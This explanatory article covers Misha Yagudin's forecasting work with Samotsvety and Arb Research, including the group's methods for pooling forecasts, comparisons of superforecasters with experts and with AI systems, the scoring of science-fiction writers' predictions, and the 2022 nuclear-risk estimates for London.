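# Misha Yagudin's forecasts of AI and existential risk with Samotsvety and Arb Research

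## Yagudin, the two organisations and how they combine forecasts

Misha Yagudin is a forecaster and research consultant who co-founded Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters, and Arb Research, a small consultancy. Both practise judgmental forecasting, which means estimating the probability of a future event by weighing evidence and past cases, usually without a formal statistical model. In 2022 and 2023 Samotsvety published probabilities for a nuclear strike on London, for the arrival of very advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and for a catastrophe caused by it. Nearly all of these probabilities combine several people's answers into one number, so their reliability depends on who the forecasters were, how accurate they had been on easier questions, and how combining their answers affected the result.

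### A tournament team and a consultancy

Samotsvety began as a team of three, Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland, in CSET-Foretell, a forecasting competition run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that later became INFER. Lifland wrote in a post for Samotsvety that the three then invited people with strong records, mostly from the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open. A few joined through social connections. Lifland conceded that this tilted the group towards effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members tend to worry about AI more than most people do.

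Yagudin founded Arb in 2021 with Gavin Leech, who has a doctorate in AI from Bristol. Arb named both as its leaders in an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and listed six months of work on forecasting, vaccine strategy, AI risk, economics and grantmaking. It does commissioned work, and most of its output is private. Its public studies include a review of whether good generalist forecasters beat subject experts.

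Yagudin's current role at Arb is less clear. The profile in Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, last updated in May 2023, describes Yagudin as running Arb. Arb's review of 2025, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research Work Portfolio*, lists "Misha" second among the 27 first names it credits, in a year when Arb had 37 projects and the equivalent of 4.8 full-time staff. But Arb's home page as of March 2026, saved in Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research*, lists only Leech and Charles Dillon. So Yagudin was still contributing in 2025 and may since have stopped running the firm, but this isn't enough to conclude that Yagudin has left.

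### What the track record measures

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. But good calibration doesn't make forecasts informative. If five of ten yes-or-no questions turn out "yes", someone who answered 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which events were more likely.

The Brier score reflects the difference. It is the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The 50% forecaster scores 0.25. A second forecaster says 80% on five questions and 20% on the other five, and four of the first five events happen and one of the other five does. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but has eight gaps of 0.2 and two of 0.8, which gives a score of (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)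 / 10 = 0.16. A third forecaster says 100% where the second said 80%, and 0% where the second said 20%. This overconfidence raises the score to 0.20, because each of the two misses has a squared gap of 1.

On Good Judgment Open, Yagudin's Brier score is 0.185 against a median of 0.275, a ratio of 0.67. Twelve members of the group report this ratio, with values from 0.63 to 0.82, and only Jonathan Mann and Tolga Bilge have lower, and therefore better, ratios than Yagudin. The site adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so its scores on yes-or-no questions are double those in the example, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.5.

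Samotsvety's best-known results come from Foretell, where it took first place in both of the first two seasons. Foretell ranked teams by a relative score, which measured how far their Brier scores fell below those of other forecasters on the same questions, so a more negative number is better.

| Season | Samotsvety | Next-best team | The platform's "Pro Forecasters" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.912 | −0.062 | not given |
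| 2021 | −3.259 | −0.889 | −0.267 |

The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Samotsvety quotes on its home page, called the group "around twice as good as the next-best team" by relative Brier score. It would be a mistake to read that as half the error. Two Brier scores on a single question can never differ by more than 2, so a figure of −3.259 has to be a total over many questions, and a team can lengthen its lead by answering more of them as well as by answering better. Individually, Yagudin's profile claims seventh place in the first season and third in the second. (The group's own summary of 2021 lists first, second, fourth and fifth, so one of the entries is out, or the site has recalculated its rankings.)

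Two consecutive wins by such margins are hard to attribute to luck. Some of the group's other results are weaker evidence of skill. The group recruited people because they had done well, and people chosen that way will on average have been a bit lucky. Its fourth place on another site, Insight Prediction, came from one large bet that Russia would invade Ukraine.

The more serious limit is that the record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within 12 months, as Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023) noted in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*. Forecasters find out when they were wrong on such questions and adjust, but nobody has had that feedback on what AI will do by 2100. When a reader asked under the post whether the group also made one-year forecasts about AI, Yagudin replied that they had written down "soft expectations" for the next generation of language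 models but did not intend to share them on the forum. A public record of such forecasts would have helped outsiders more than further forecasts about geopolitics.

A good Brier score is also almost no evidence that a forecaster can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. If the event does not happen, a 1% forecast scores 0.0001 and a 0.1% forecast scores 0.000001, a difference too small to notice in any average. This limits what Brier scores can show about the nuclear forecasts, which consist largely of probabilities that small.

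### From seven answers to one

In October 2022, seven forecasters each estimated the probability that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month. *Samotsvety nuclear risk update October 2022* (Sempere and Yagudin, 2022) lists their estimates as 27%, 4%, 2%, 0.1%, 9%, 8% and 7%. The group's combined forecast was 5.3%.

To get there, first drop the highest answer (0.27) and the lowest (0.001). Then turn each of the remaining five into odds by dividing the probability by one minus itself:

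| Probability | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0204 |
| 0.04 | 0.0417 |
| 0.07 | 0.0753 |
| 0.08 | 0.0870 |
| 0.09 | 0.0989 |

The next step is to take the geometric mean of the five odds, which is the fifth root of their product. The product is about 0.00000055 and its fifth root is 0.0560. Converting these odds back into a probability gives 0.0560 / 1.0560 = 0.053.

Samotsvety first published 8.6%, but a reader who tried to reproduce that figure got 5.3%. The group replied that it had missed an estimate, and it corrected the post. It also said it would look for more forecasters, because individual forecasters had turned out to affect the result so much.

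One reason to pool forecasts with the geometric mean of odds, rather than average the probabilities, is that an average barely reflects differences between small probabilities. If one of seven forecasters moves from 1% to 0.01%, the average falls by only about a seventh of a percentage point, even though that forecaster now considers the event a hundred times less likely. The geometric mean of the odds falls by nearly half. Another reason is that the geometric mean is consistent with Bayes' rule. News that is three times as likely if the event is coming as if it is not should triple every forecaster's odds. This also triples the geometric mean, so, unlike with a plain average, it makes no difference whether the group pools its forecasts before or after hearing the news.

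A single answer very close to zero can sharply lower a geometric mean. If the lowest October forecaster had said 0.00001 instead of 0.001, the pooled figure without trimming would have dropped from 4.0% to 2.1%. Outliers had already had a similar effect in March 2022, when Samotsvety (2022) estimated the risk of dying in a nuclear explosion in London over the following month at 24 micromorts (a micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death). With the two extreme forecasts left in, the figure was 3.1. The group said it preferred the trimmed number because the outliers were so extreme. It also knew of a more elaborate pooling formula but didn't use it, partly because its members did not yet fully understand it and partly because they thought it more at risk of overfitting (fitting quirks in past data).

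How much the choice matters depends on how far apart the forecasters are. Here are four ways of combining the October answers, for the question above and for the next one in the chain, whether nuclear conflict would spread beyond Ukraine within a month of such a use:

| Method | Use in Ukraine | Spread beyond Ukraine, given use |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds, trimmed | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds, untrimmed | 4.0% | 1.2% |
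| Median | 7.0% | 5.0% |
| Plain average | 8.2% | 8.6% |

The spread is tolerable for the first question. Multiplying the two steps, as the group did, gives a 0.13% chance of both happening with the trimmed method and 0.70% with plain averages of the same answers, about five times as much. The choice of method mattered much less in January 2023, when eight forecasters gave probabilities between 20% and 40% that artificial general intelligence (AGI, defined for that survey as a system able to pass a very demanding Turing test) would arrive by 2030. Yagudin and colleagues trimmed nothing and reported a plain mean of 31% and a pooled-odds figure of 30%.

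With trimming, the pooled figure does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest forecasts were. The forecaster at 27% could have said 95% and the result would still have been 5.3%. But those two forecasters still affect the result, as Samotsvety pointed out, because if the person at 0.1% had not taken part, the 2% forecast would have become the lowest and been dropped instead. The pooled figure would then have been 6.7%. Without the person at 27%, it would have been 4.6%.

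Whether this is a loss depends on how one views outliers. The October update tentatively suggests that dropping the top and bottom filters out the least accurate forecasts. One commenter was harsher, concluding that the method mainly screened out answers nobody had thought through. The commenter had calculated that the highest and lowest forecasters' odds on the first question differed by a factor of 369, and found several answers elsewhere in the survey implausible. Samotsvety replied that some of the inconsistencies came from working fast, as an emergency team would. That is a fair excuse for the individual answers, but it doesn't rebut the commenter's description of the method.

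*Average probabilities, not log odds* raises a different objection, which would apply even to careful forecasters. In its example, one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and a listener has no idea which to trust. Pooling the odds gives about 3.2%, but if each expert is equally likely to be right, the probability is the average, 5.5%. The right method depends on why the forecasters differ. Pooling odds is reasonable if they have all looked at much the same situation and each has read it with some error. If they hold rival views of the world and only one can be correct, the average is right, and dropping the most worried forecaster may mean dropping the one whose view is correct. Both seem partly true of the October question, because the forecasters shared their news sources but several wrote that they did not understand how Vladimir Putin was making decisions. A reader deciding whether to leave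 a city would do better to treat 5.3% as the low end of a range that runs up to about 8%.

Pooling forecasts is widely accepted. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 86% of the winning entries in a fall 2025 tournament for forecasting bots combined several forecasts. It also found that recalibration, which adjusts probabilities to correct for a forecaster's past over- or underconfidence, improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by a further 0.016 points. Samotsvety's method doesn't include recalibration, which would be hard to add for questions about nuclear war or the year 2100 because there are no past results to correct against.

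### Which numbers are Yagudin's

Yagudin had a hand in all four of the main forecasts, but not the same hand.

| Forecast | Written by | Yagudin's part | Answers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear risk to London, March 2022 | Sempere, with Lifland and Yagudin | Collaborator and forecaster | 8 |
| AI risk, September 2022 | Lifland | Forecaster only | 11 |
| Nuclear update, October 2022 | Sempere and Yagudin | Co-author and forecaster | 7 |
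| AGI timelines, January 2023 | Yagudin, Mann and Sempere | Co-author | 8 |

Yagudin bears less responsibility for the AI-risk post, the source of the group's most alarming figures, than for its other posts. Lifland wrote it in the first person, ran the survey and chose how to combine the answers. The post's opinions about whose AI forecasts deserve weight are also his.

Co-signing a post also doesn't mean that Yagudin held its headline probability. In October 2022 the group thanked seven people, including Yagudin, for forecasts and published seven unlabelled numbers between 0.1% and 27%. One of them is Yagudin's, but readers can't tell which. The January 2023 post has eight rows of forecasts, labelled F1 to F9 with F2 missing, and thanks ten people, including Yagudin, for "contributing to the discussion and/or submitting forecasts". Yagudin may or may not have submitted one of the eight.

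## Arb's studies of who forecasts well

Samotsvety chose its members for their forecasting records rather than their knowledge of nuclear weapons or AI. That is a good policy only if skilled generalists can at least match specialists. In March 2022, the month of Samotsvety's London forecast, Leech and Yagudin posted *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* on the Effective Altruism Forum. They looked for evidence that generalists can match specialists and found less than the reputation of superforecasters would suggest.

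### Forecasters against experts

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, paid for the review, which took 2.1 person-weeks. Leech and Yagudin started from a few known studies, followed up their references, and searched for research on prediction markets in niche subjects such as films and Supreme Court rulings.

They were 99% confident that good forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models. But surprisingly few studies had tested whether they beat experts. In the best of these, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. In others, the experts had aims besides accuracy, or there were too few of them for a good pool. Only one study, an unpublished extension of work by Sell and colleagues, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better.

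Leech found that the main experiment in Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* compared specialists with other PhDs working outside their own area. Tetlock called the second group "dilettantes" and explained the word only in the last appendix. The book therefore doesn't show that top generalists match experts, although many people remember it that way.

### The claim about intelligence analysts

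The most famous evidence for superforecasters was that they had beaten intelligence analysts with access to classified information. *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021), a paper for the forecasting company Good Judgment, put their advantage at "over 30%". The figure goes back to a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. The academic Good Judgment Project competed as a team and named the most accurate 2% of its forecasters superforecasters. Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and colleagues compared the project's forecasts on 139 questions with the prices on a prediction market for intelligence staff.

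The project's best method had an average daily Brier score of 0.15, against 0.23 for the analysts' market, so its error was 34.7% lower. The method took each person's latest forecast and gave more weight to people with a good record, relevant expertise and a promising psychometric profile. It then extremised the combined probability, pushing it towards 0 or 1, because each forecaster usually knows only part of the evidence. If ten people each have a different reason for saying 70%, someone who knew all ten reasons would say more than 70%. A simple way to extremise is to raise the odds to a power. Squaring the odds for 70% (2.33) gives 5.44, or a probability of 84%.

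Without this processing, the forecasters did much worse. Their own prediction market was about as accurate as the analysts' market, and the plain average of their forecasts was notably less accurate than the analysts' market. Leech and Yagudin therefore thought that the pooling method explained part of the 34.7%, and were 85% confident in their reading of the study. Nobody knows how well the analysts would have done with the same pooling.

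Tim Oliver, a commenter on the review, pointed out other possible explanations. The project's forecasters received $150 in gift cards for a year's work, and analysts may trust secret information too much. But either of these should also have helped the project's traders against the analysts, and the traders' market did only about as well as the analysts. Pooling is the more likely explanation, although the study didn't isolate it. Goldstein and colleagues also picked the winning method after seeing the results, but this is less of a worry because several other methods came within 2% of it.

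It is also unclear how well the analysts' market represents expert opinion. Another commenter, Christian Ruhl, noted that analysts tend to specialise while the questions ranged widely, so a price could reflect a specialist in the Horn of Africa guessing about the rouble. One study found that the market outperformed the analysts' ordinary written reports, but *Too soon to tell* (Mandel, 2019) disputed this. The study relied on five analysts to translate the reports into probabilities, and the reports looked more accurate when the translator was a better forecaster. Forecasters who beat the market may therefore not have outperformed the analysts' best work.

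### How Yagudin came to correct the review

The review originally said that superforecasters had outperformed the intelligence community in Goldstein's study. Oliver objected the next day that the winning method had used forecasts from thousands of ordinary participants and only a few dozen superforecasters.

Yagudin at first defended the wording, noting that members of the Good Judgment Project had described the result that way in a 2017 paper and that Good Judgment cited the study on its website for the same purpose. He also argued that the method must be at least as good as superforecasters "by construction", because the researchers could have given superforecasters all the weight if that had worked better. Oliver replied by asking whether anyone had checked with Good Judgment.

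Arb emailed Good Judgment on 8 March, and Leech and Yagudin changed "superforecasters" to "the Good Judgment Project's best-performing aggregation method". On 14 March Yagudin reported that Good Judgment had confirmed the study had no superforecaster-only pool. Yagudin also conceded that the earlier citations were misleading and that the two knew of no research comparing superforecasters with the analysts' market. It had been reasonable to rely on the project's own researchers, but the argument "by construction" was weaker because it inferred what the data contained from what the researchers could have done with them. The correction took a week and did not change the point about pooling.

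Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment, replied on the forum that the company's own imprecise language had added to the confusion. As an indirect comparison, they added that superforecasters had their own prediction market in the tournament's fourth year, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the pooling method that had beaten the analysts the year before.

This suggests that a market of superforecasters would also have beaten the analysts' market. The evidence is weak, because it combines results from two different years, and finding no significant difference between two methods doesn't show that they are equally good. But it is a reason to doubt that the whole 34.7% came from how the forecasts were pooled. If a market of superforecasters can match the best algorithm, selecting the right people may help about as much as processing their answers.

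Yagudin took from the review that prediction markets do notably worse than well-designed prediction pools, at least when there is little trading. This fitted a 2021 report on prediction markets inside companies, in which Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland had concluded that they mostly fail to catch on.

### Who should forecast AI

For questions about AI, Leech and Yagudin suggested looking beyond generalists to machine-learning researchers who enjoy forecasting. Predicting what larger models will be able to do requires some understanding of how they work, and involving researchers might also make them less hostile to forecasting. Leech and Yagudin were only 40% confident in this suggestion.

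Arb has also drawn up a list of AI questions that the forecasting site Metaculus has used, and four of its members, including Leech and Yagudin, wrote a survey of the field with the computer scientist Simson Garfinkel. The survey, *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024), covers research up to January 2023 on problems from aligning AI with human goals to its effects on jobs and geopolitics. Yagudin helped to write the analysis of each problem. The survey starts by supposing that AI has turned out well by 2050 and then considers what people must have solved, so it isn't a forecast. In a historical section, Garfinkel and Leech warn that many of the survey's claims about AI's limits could be out of date within a year or two.

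The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, was a better test of the suggestion. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, its 169 superforecasters and domain experts worked through four stages over four months, with incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither specialists nor generalists moved the other side much on the central disagreement.

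By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, including four about AI. These are the probabilities that the two groups had given to what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
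| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times as much probability. Multiplying the four ratios together would favour them by about 65 to 1, but that treats the questions as independent. All four depended largely on how fast language models improved, so the outcomes are more like one surprise than four. The experts didn't expect such fast improvement either. On the olympiad question, their 8.6% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.84, compared with 0.95 for a forecast of 2.3% and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

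Lack of technical knowledge may be only part of the reason the superforecasters did worse. On climate technology, they also expected less change than the experts did, but there they were closer to the truth. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and experts 600,000. A general habit of expecting slow change would explain both results, and would make superforecasters a poor guide to AI for as long as it keeps advancing quickly.

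Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts had similar accuracy. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, not a significant difference. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, as Leech and Yagudin would have expected. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This is evidence against the review's claim, made with 95% confidence, that forecasters beat simple models, though many of the questions concerned rare events or slow trends, which suit such rules. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

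The institute also compared people's accuracy on these questions with their forecasts of the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. Samotsvety's strong record on short-run questions is therefore little reason to prefer its long-run forecasts to those of forecasters with weaker short-run records.

### AI systems as forecasters

Since the review, AI systems have become serious competitors to superforecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (Stadie, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The system searches the news, uses a supervising model to reconcile several forecasts of the same event, and corrects the result for known biases in language models.

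In July 2026, the institute replied to Scott Alexander's post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. It announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, so a gap as large as the one observed would be common if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16, which leave more room for a real human lead that the benchmark is too noisy to confirm.

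ForecastBench generates some of its questions automatically from data such as economic series and share prices, and AI systems had already caught up on these in May. It takes the rest from prediction platforms, and these more often call for judgment about one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions, which no AI system that the institute had tested under a public name had done before.

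Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute was comparing improving machines with an old human score. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found a different problem with the market questions, which give forecasters the current market price. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026, 442 had done worse than that price, and none had reliably beaten it. Copying the price would have earned a high rank, so a high rank on these questions is weak evidence of independent judgment.

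Humans had a clearer lead in live tournaments on Metaculus. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists four consecutive quarters, up to mid-2025, in which professional forecasters outscored the bots, by a statistically significant margin in all but one. These results are more than a year old. The best systems are probably close to superforecasters on short-run questions by now, but nobody has shown that they are any better at forecasting the year 2100.

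### Three science-fiction writers

Scoring old predictions is one way to learn about long-range forecasting. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, asked Arb to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they had thought a good deal about future technology but were famous for their stories, which reduced the risk of picking people known for having been right.

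Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and left out their fiction. It used pattern-matching software and manual reading to extract predictions about technology and its effects, and contractors helped mark each one as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". They also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something no existing trend pointed to. Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually assumed the average time horizon of the same author's dated ones. It offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet entry they persuaded it to change.

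Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, gives the counts for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky's percentages leave out the ambiguous cases and near misses. The last column here puts them back into the total:

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, as a share of right and wrong | Right, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
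| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

The choice matters most for predictions purely about what technology would be able to do. Asimov's rate on these falls from 73% to 48%, Clarke's from 51% to 43% and Heinlein's from 41% to 35%. The true figures lie in between, because near misses were wrong but some ambiguous predictions may have been right.

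Karnofsky found Asimov impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein bad, and judged the overall record "fine". In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones. Arb itself concluded, in the abstract of *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022), that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

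Strict scorers would throw out many of the predictions that Arb marked as right, and the hit rates would fall further. Arb warned that the predictions were usually very vague, and vague predictions are hard to get wrong. One that it marked as right was only that society "may well" make full use of computers' ability to foster human creativity. Several of Heinlein's successes were safe bets that something probably impossible, such as time travel, would not happen.

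Scorers can also disagree about clear predictions. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. Ten of the extracted predictions matched ones in Arb's list, and the model gave seven of those the same score as Arb did. The model generally scored more harshly than Arb, even though Spicer had adjusted its instructions to bring its scores closer to Arb's.

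A hit rate means little unless we know how likely the predictions seemed when the writers made them, and this is the bigger obstacle to either verdict. A 45% success rate is impressive if most of the predictions seemed unlikely, but poor if they seemed nearly certain. Arb's difficulty ratings were supposed to help with this, but two of the three writers did better on the predictions rated harder. Leaving out ambiguous cases, Clarke was right on 58% of the predictions rated 4 or 5 and 45% of the easier ones, and Asimov on 48% and 42%. Only Heinlein did worse on the difficult ones, with 1 right out of 17. The numbers are small, but hindsight may have affected the ratings, since a detailed prediction can look harder if it came true than if it failed.

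So the data don't show that the writers did well, and "fine" is a judgment about how impressive their successes look today. But some of those successes were specific and far from obvious in 1964, which is evidence against the view that long-range prediction is hopeless. Other futurists' records are mixed too. Karnofsky cites an assessment of Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions that found about as many true as false after ten years. A follow-up on the predictions for 2019 found nearly three times as many false as true.

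None of this measures whether the writers knew how uncertain they were, which matters more for judging probabilities like Samotsvety's. Karnofsky deliberately left confidence out of the study because he regarded it as a separate skill. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* shows how much confidence can matter. About 45% of its forecasts were right, a rate similar to Asimov's and Clarke's, but Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy read Kahn and Wiener as 90% to 95% confident. At 90%, their Brier score would be 0.45, much worse than if they had said 50% every time.

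Karnofsky argues that predictions of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) deserve serious attention if they have even a modest chance of being right. A hit rate of a third among the three writers would be enough to support that argument, but it would not help anyone decide whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 3% or 30%.

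## Nuclear risk to London and Ukraine in 2022

Two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, eight forecasters considered whether people should leave London. Five of them, including Yagudin, belonged to Samotsvety. A nuclear specialist replied in detail, working through the same steps. Arb's review had found such comparisons between forecasters and specialists to be rare.

### Ten hours of life

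Samotsvety (2022) broke the risk for the coming month into four steps. The group gave a 0.067% chance of a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO that killed at least one person. If that happened, it gave an 18% chance that a weapon would hit central London and a 25% chance that a well-informed resident would not have left beforehand. It expected 78% of the people still there to die.

0.00067 × 0.18 × 0.25 × 0.78 = 0.0000235

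That is about 24 micromorts, or a 24-in-a-million chance of death. For someone with 50 years (about 438,000 hours) left to live, the expected loss is about 10 hours. Most people would lose more than that to missed work and hassle if they left London for a month, so the group did not recommend it.

The untrimmed figure of 3.1 micromorts is equivalent to losing little more than an hour of life. The eight individual answers ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5 micromorts, the highest of which is equivalent to losing about two days of life.

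Some readers thought the forecast far too low for such a dangerous month. One guessed in the comments under Samotsvety's post that it was out by a factor of 10 to 100. Yagudin replied with an argument about how far a crisis can raise a risk. The long-run average already includes the bad periods, so

P(war | crisis) ≤ P(war) / P(crisis).

Yagudin thought a sensible forecaster would have put the chance of a crisis this bad above 10% beforehand. If so, the risk during the crisis can be at most ten times the average. The commenter dropped the factor of 100 but kept the factor of 10.

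The reliability of Yagudin's ceiling depends on the estimate of average risk used to calculate it. Lifland put the ordinary risk at 0.1% a year and multiplied it by ten, which already reaches the ceiling. Luisa Rodriguez had estimated the risk at 0.38% a year in Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia*. Using her estimate would raise the ceiling to 3.8%, nearly five times the group's forecast of 0.8% a year.

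A small chance that the forecast was far too low can also raise the expected risk substantially. Lifland first thought there was a 20% chance that it was ten times too low and a 5% chance that it was a hundred times too low. Another commenter calculated that these chances would make the expected risk almost eight times the published estimate. After reading Yagudin's argument, Lifland cut both chances sharply but still concluded that the estimate should roughly double.

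### A specialist's answer

J. Peter Scoblic, a fellow at the think tank New America, had worked in the US Senate on approving New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. Josh Rosenberg of Philip Tetlock's research team edited Scoblic's critique, which appeared in late March.

Scoblic first objected that nobody has ever used nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed state, so there is no base rate to start from. The group had set its starting point below Rodriguez's, partly because of "new de-escalation methods" since the Cold War, but it linked to a page about the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which dates from 1963. Scoblic thought the danger had grown because most of the arms-control treaties had collapsed and both countries were developing low-yield weapons that leaders might find easier to use.

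Scoblic preferred to begin with conventional war, for which history offers at least some parallels. A 5% chance of a Russia–NATO war within a year, multiplied by a 25% chance of its turning nuclear, gives 1.25% a year, or about 0.10% a month. The rest of the chain follows Samotsvety's:

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia–NATO nuclear exchange within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.5 |
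| London hit, given an exchange | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| Failure to escape, given a hit | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| Death, given all of these | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| Total | 24 micromorts | 370 micromorts | 15 |

At a risk of 370 micromorts (a 370-in-a-million chance of death), a month in London means an expected loss of nearly a week of life, and whether to leave becomes a close call. Yet Scoblic was staying at home, a few blocks from the White House, and would happily have attended a conference in London. Conventional fighting would almost certainly come before a nuclear attack, which would leave time to reconsider.

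Yagudin and Sempere answered that two corrections would close the gap. The first concerned escape, since their readers were unusually alert and some had already chosen the events that would make them leave. Scoblic had assumed that people would wait until nuclear weapons were in use, and agreed that those who left earlier would have better chances. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Ukraine Post #8*, accepted both figures for the chance of not escaping in time, 25% for someone who leaves when Russia and NATO start fighting and 70% for someone who waits for the first nuclear weapon. This part of the gap therefore comes mostly from two readings of the question, which differ on when people would leave.

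The second correction was to Rodriguez's 0.38%, a plain average of several estimates. Pooling their odds gives 0.13%, and Yagudin and Sempere thought this could lower Scoblic's risk of an exchange by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Scoblic agreed that it would bring the number down "a bit". But the 1.25% in Scoblic's chain doesn't come from Rodriguez's average, so the correction doesn't change it directly. Pooling the odds also isn't clearly better here. Yagudin and Sempere noted that the superforecasters in Rodriguez's sample gave estimates about ten times lower than the experts did, and the plain average is safer if the two groups hold rival views of the world.

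A later survey gives some support to the higher starting point. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* reports that it questioned 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters. The experts' median forecast, reported by Harvard Kennedy School, was a 5% chance by 2045 of a nuclear war killing at least 10 million people, or about 0.25% a year over two decades. That forecast covers every country but excludes smaller nuclear wars.

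Scoblic's estimate remains higher than Samotsvety's even with both corrections. Removing the whole difference over escape lowers Scoblic's total to 132 micromorts. Yagudin and Sempere said this would put it within the range of their own forecasters, but the highest of those forecasts was 112.5. Removing the whole difference over a nuclear exchange as well still leaves Scoblic's total 3.6 times higher. Correcting that step by a factor of 3 would bring the totals closer, but it would also put Scoblic's probability of an exchange below Samotsvety's, which would hide their disagreement about what happens after an exchange begins.

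### Can a nuclear war stop?

That disagreement is the largest of the three. Samotsvety gave London an 18% chance of being hit in a nuclear war between Russia and NATO, which implied that such a war would probably stop before reaching the city. Scoblic called this a confident answer to a question that strategists have argued over since the start of the Cold War. Russian doctrine lists political centres as targets, each side has a reason to fire before it loses its weapons, and an American commander had said that a 2018 exercise "ends bad" every time, in global nuclear war. Scoblic thought 50% would be reasonable given so little data, then went up to 65%.

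The group denied that ignorance implies a probability of 50%. It gave an example with four possible outcomes: a single accident, containment in Ukraine, containment in Europe, or escalation as far as London. Someone with no idea which would happen should give each 25%, and the last becomes less likely because neither side would want to lose its capital. Scoblic replied that the answer depends on how the outcomes are divided. Splitting "containment in Ukraine" into one battlefield, one region and the whole country would make escalation seem less likely, even though no one had learned anything new.

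Scoblic is right about this, but the objection applies equally to 50%, which comes from listing two possibilities. Neither number follows from ignorance alone, so an argument for either has to rest on how governments would behave. Both accounts of that behavior are plausible, and giving them equal weight puts the chance of London being hit at about 42%. This raises the group's total from 24 to 54 micromorts, or one day of life lost. The increase would probably not have changed the advice.

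They also disagreed about whether such events have usable probabilities. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where past cases supply the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not. Scoblic considered nuclear war close to a textbook case of Knightian uncertainty. He quoted the nuclear analyst James Acton, who had said he could not estimate the probability of nuclear use even to the nearest order of magnitude.

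Samotsvety's answer used Laplace's law of succession, which gives an event a probability of 1 / (n + 2) in the next year after n years without one. Sempere counted 69 years from 1953, which gives 1/71, or 1.4%, and halved it because the law tends to overestimate. The resulting 0.7% is close to the group's 0.8%.

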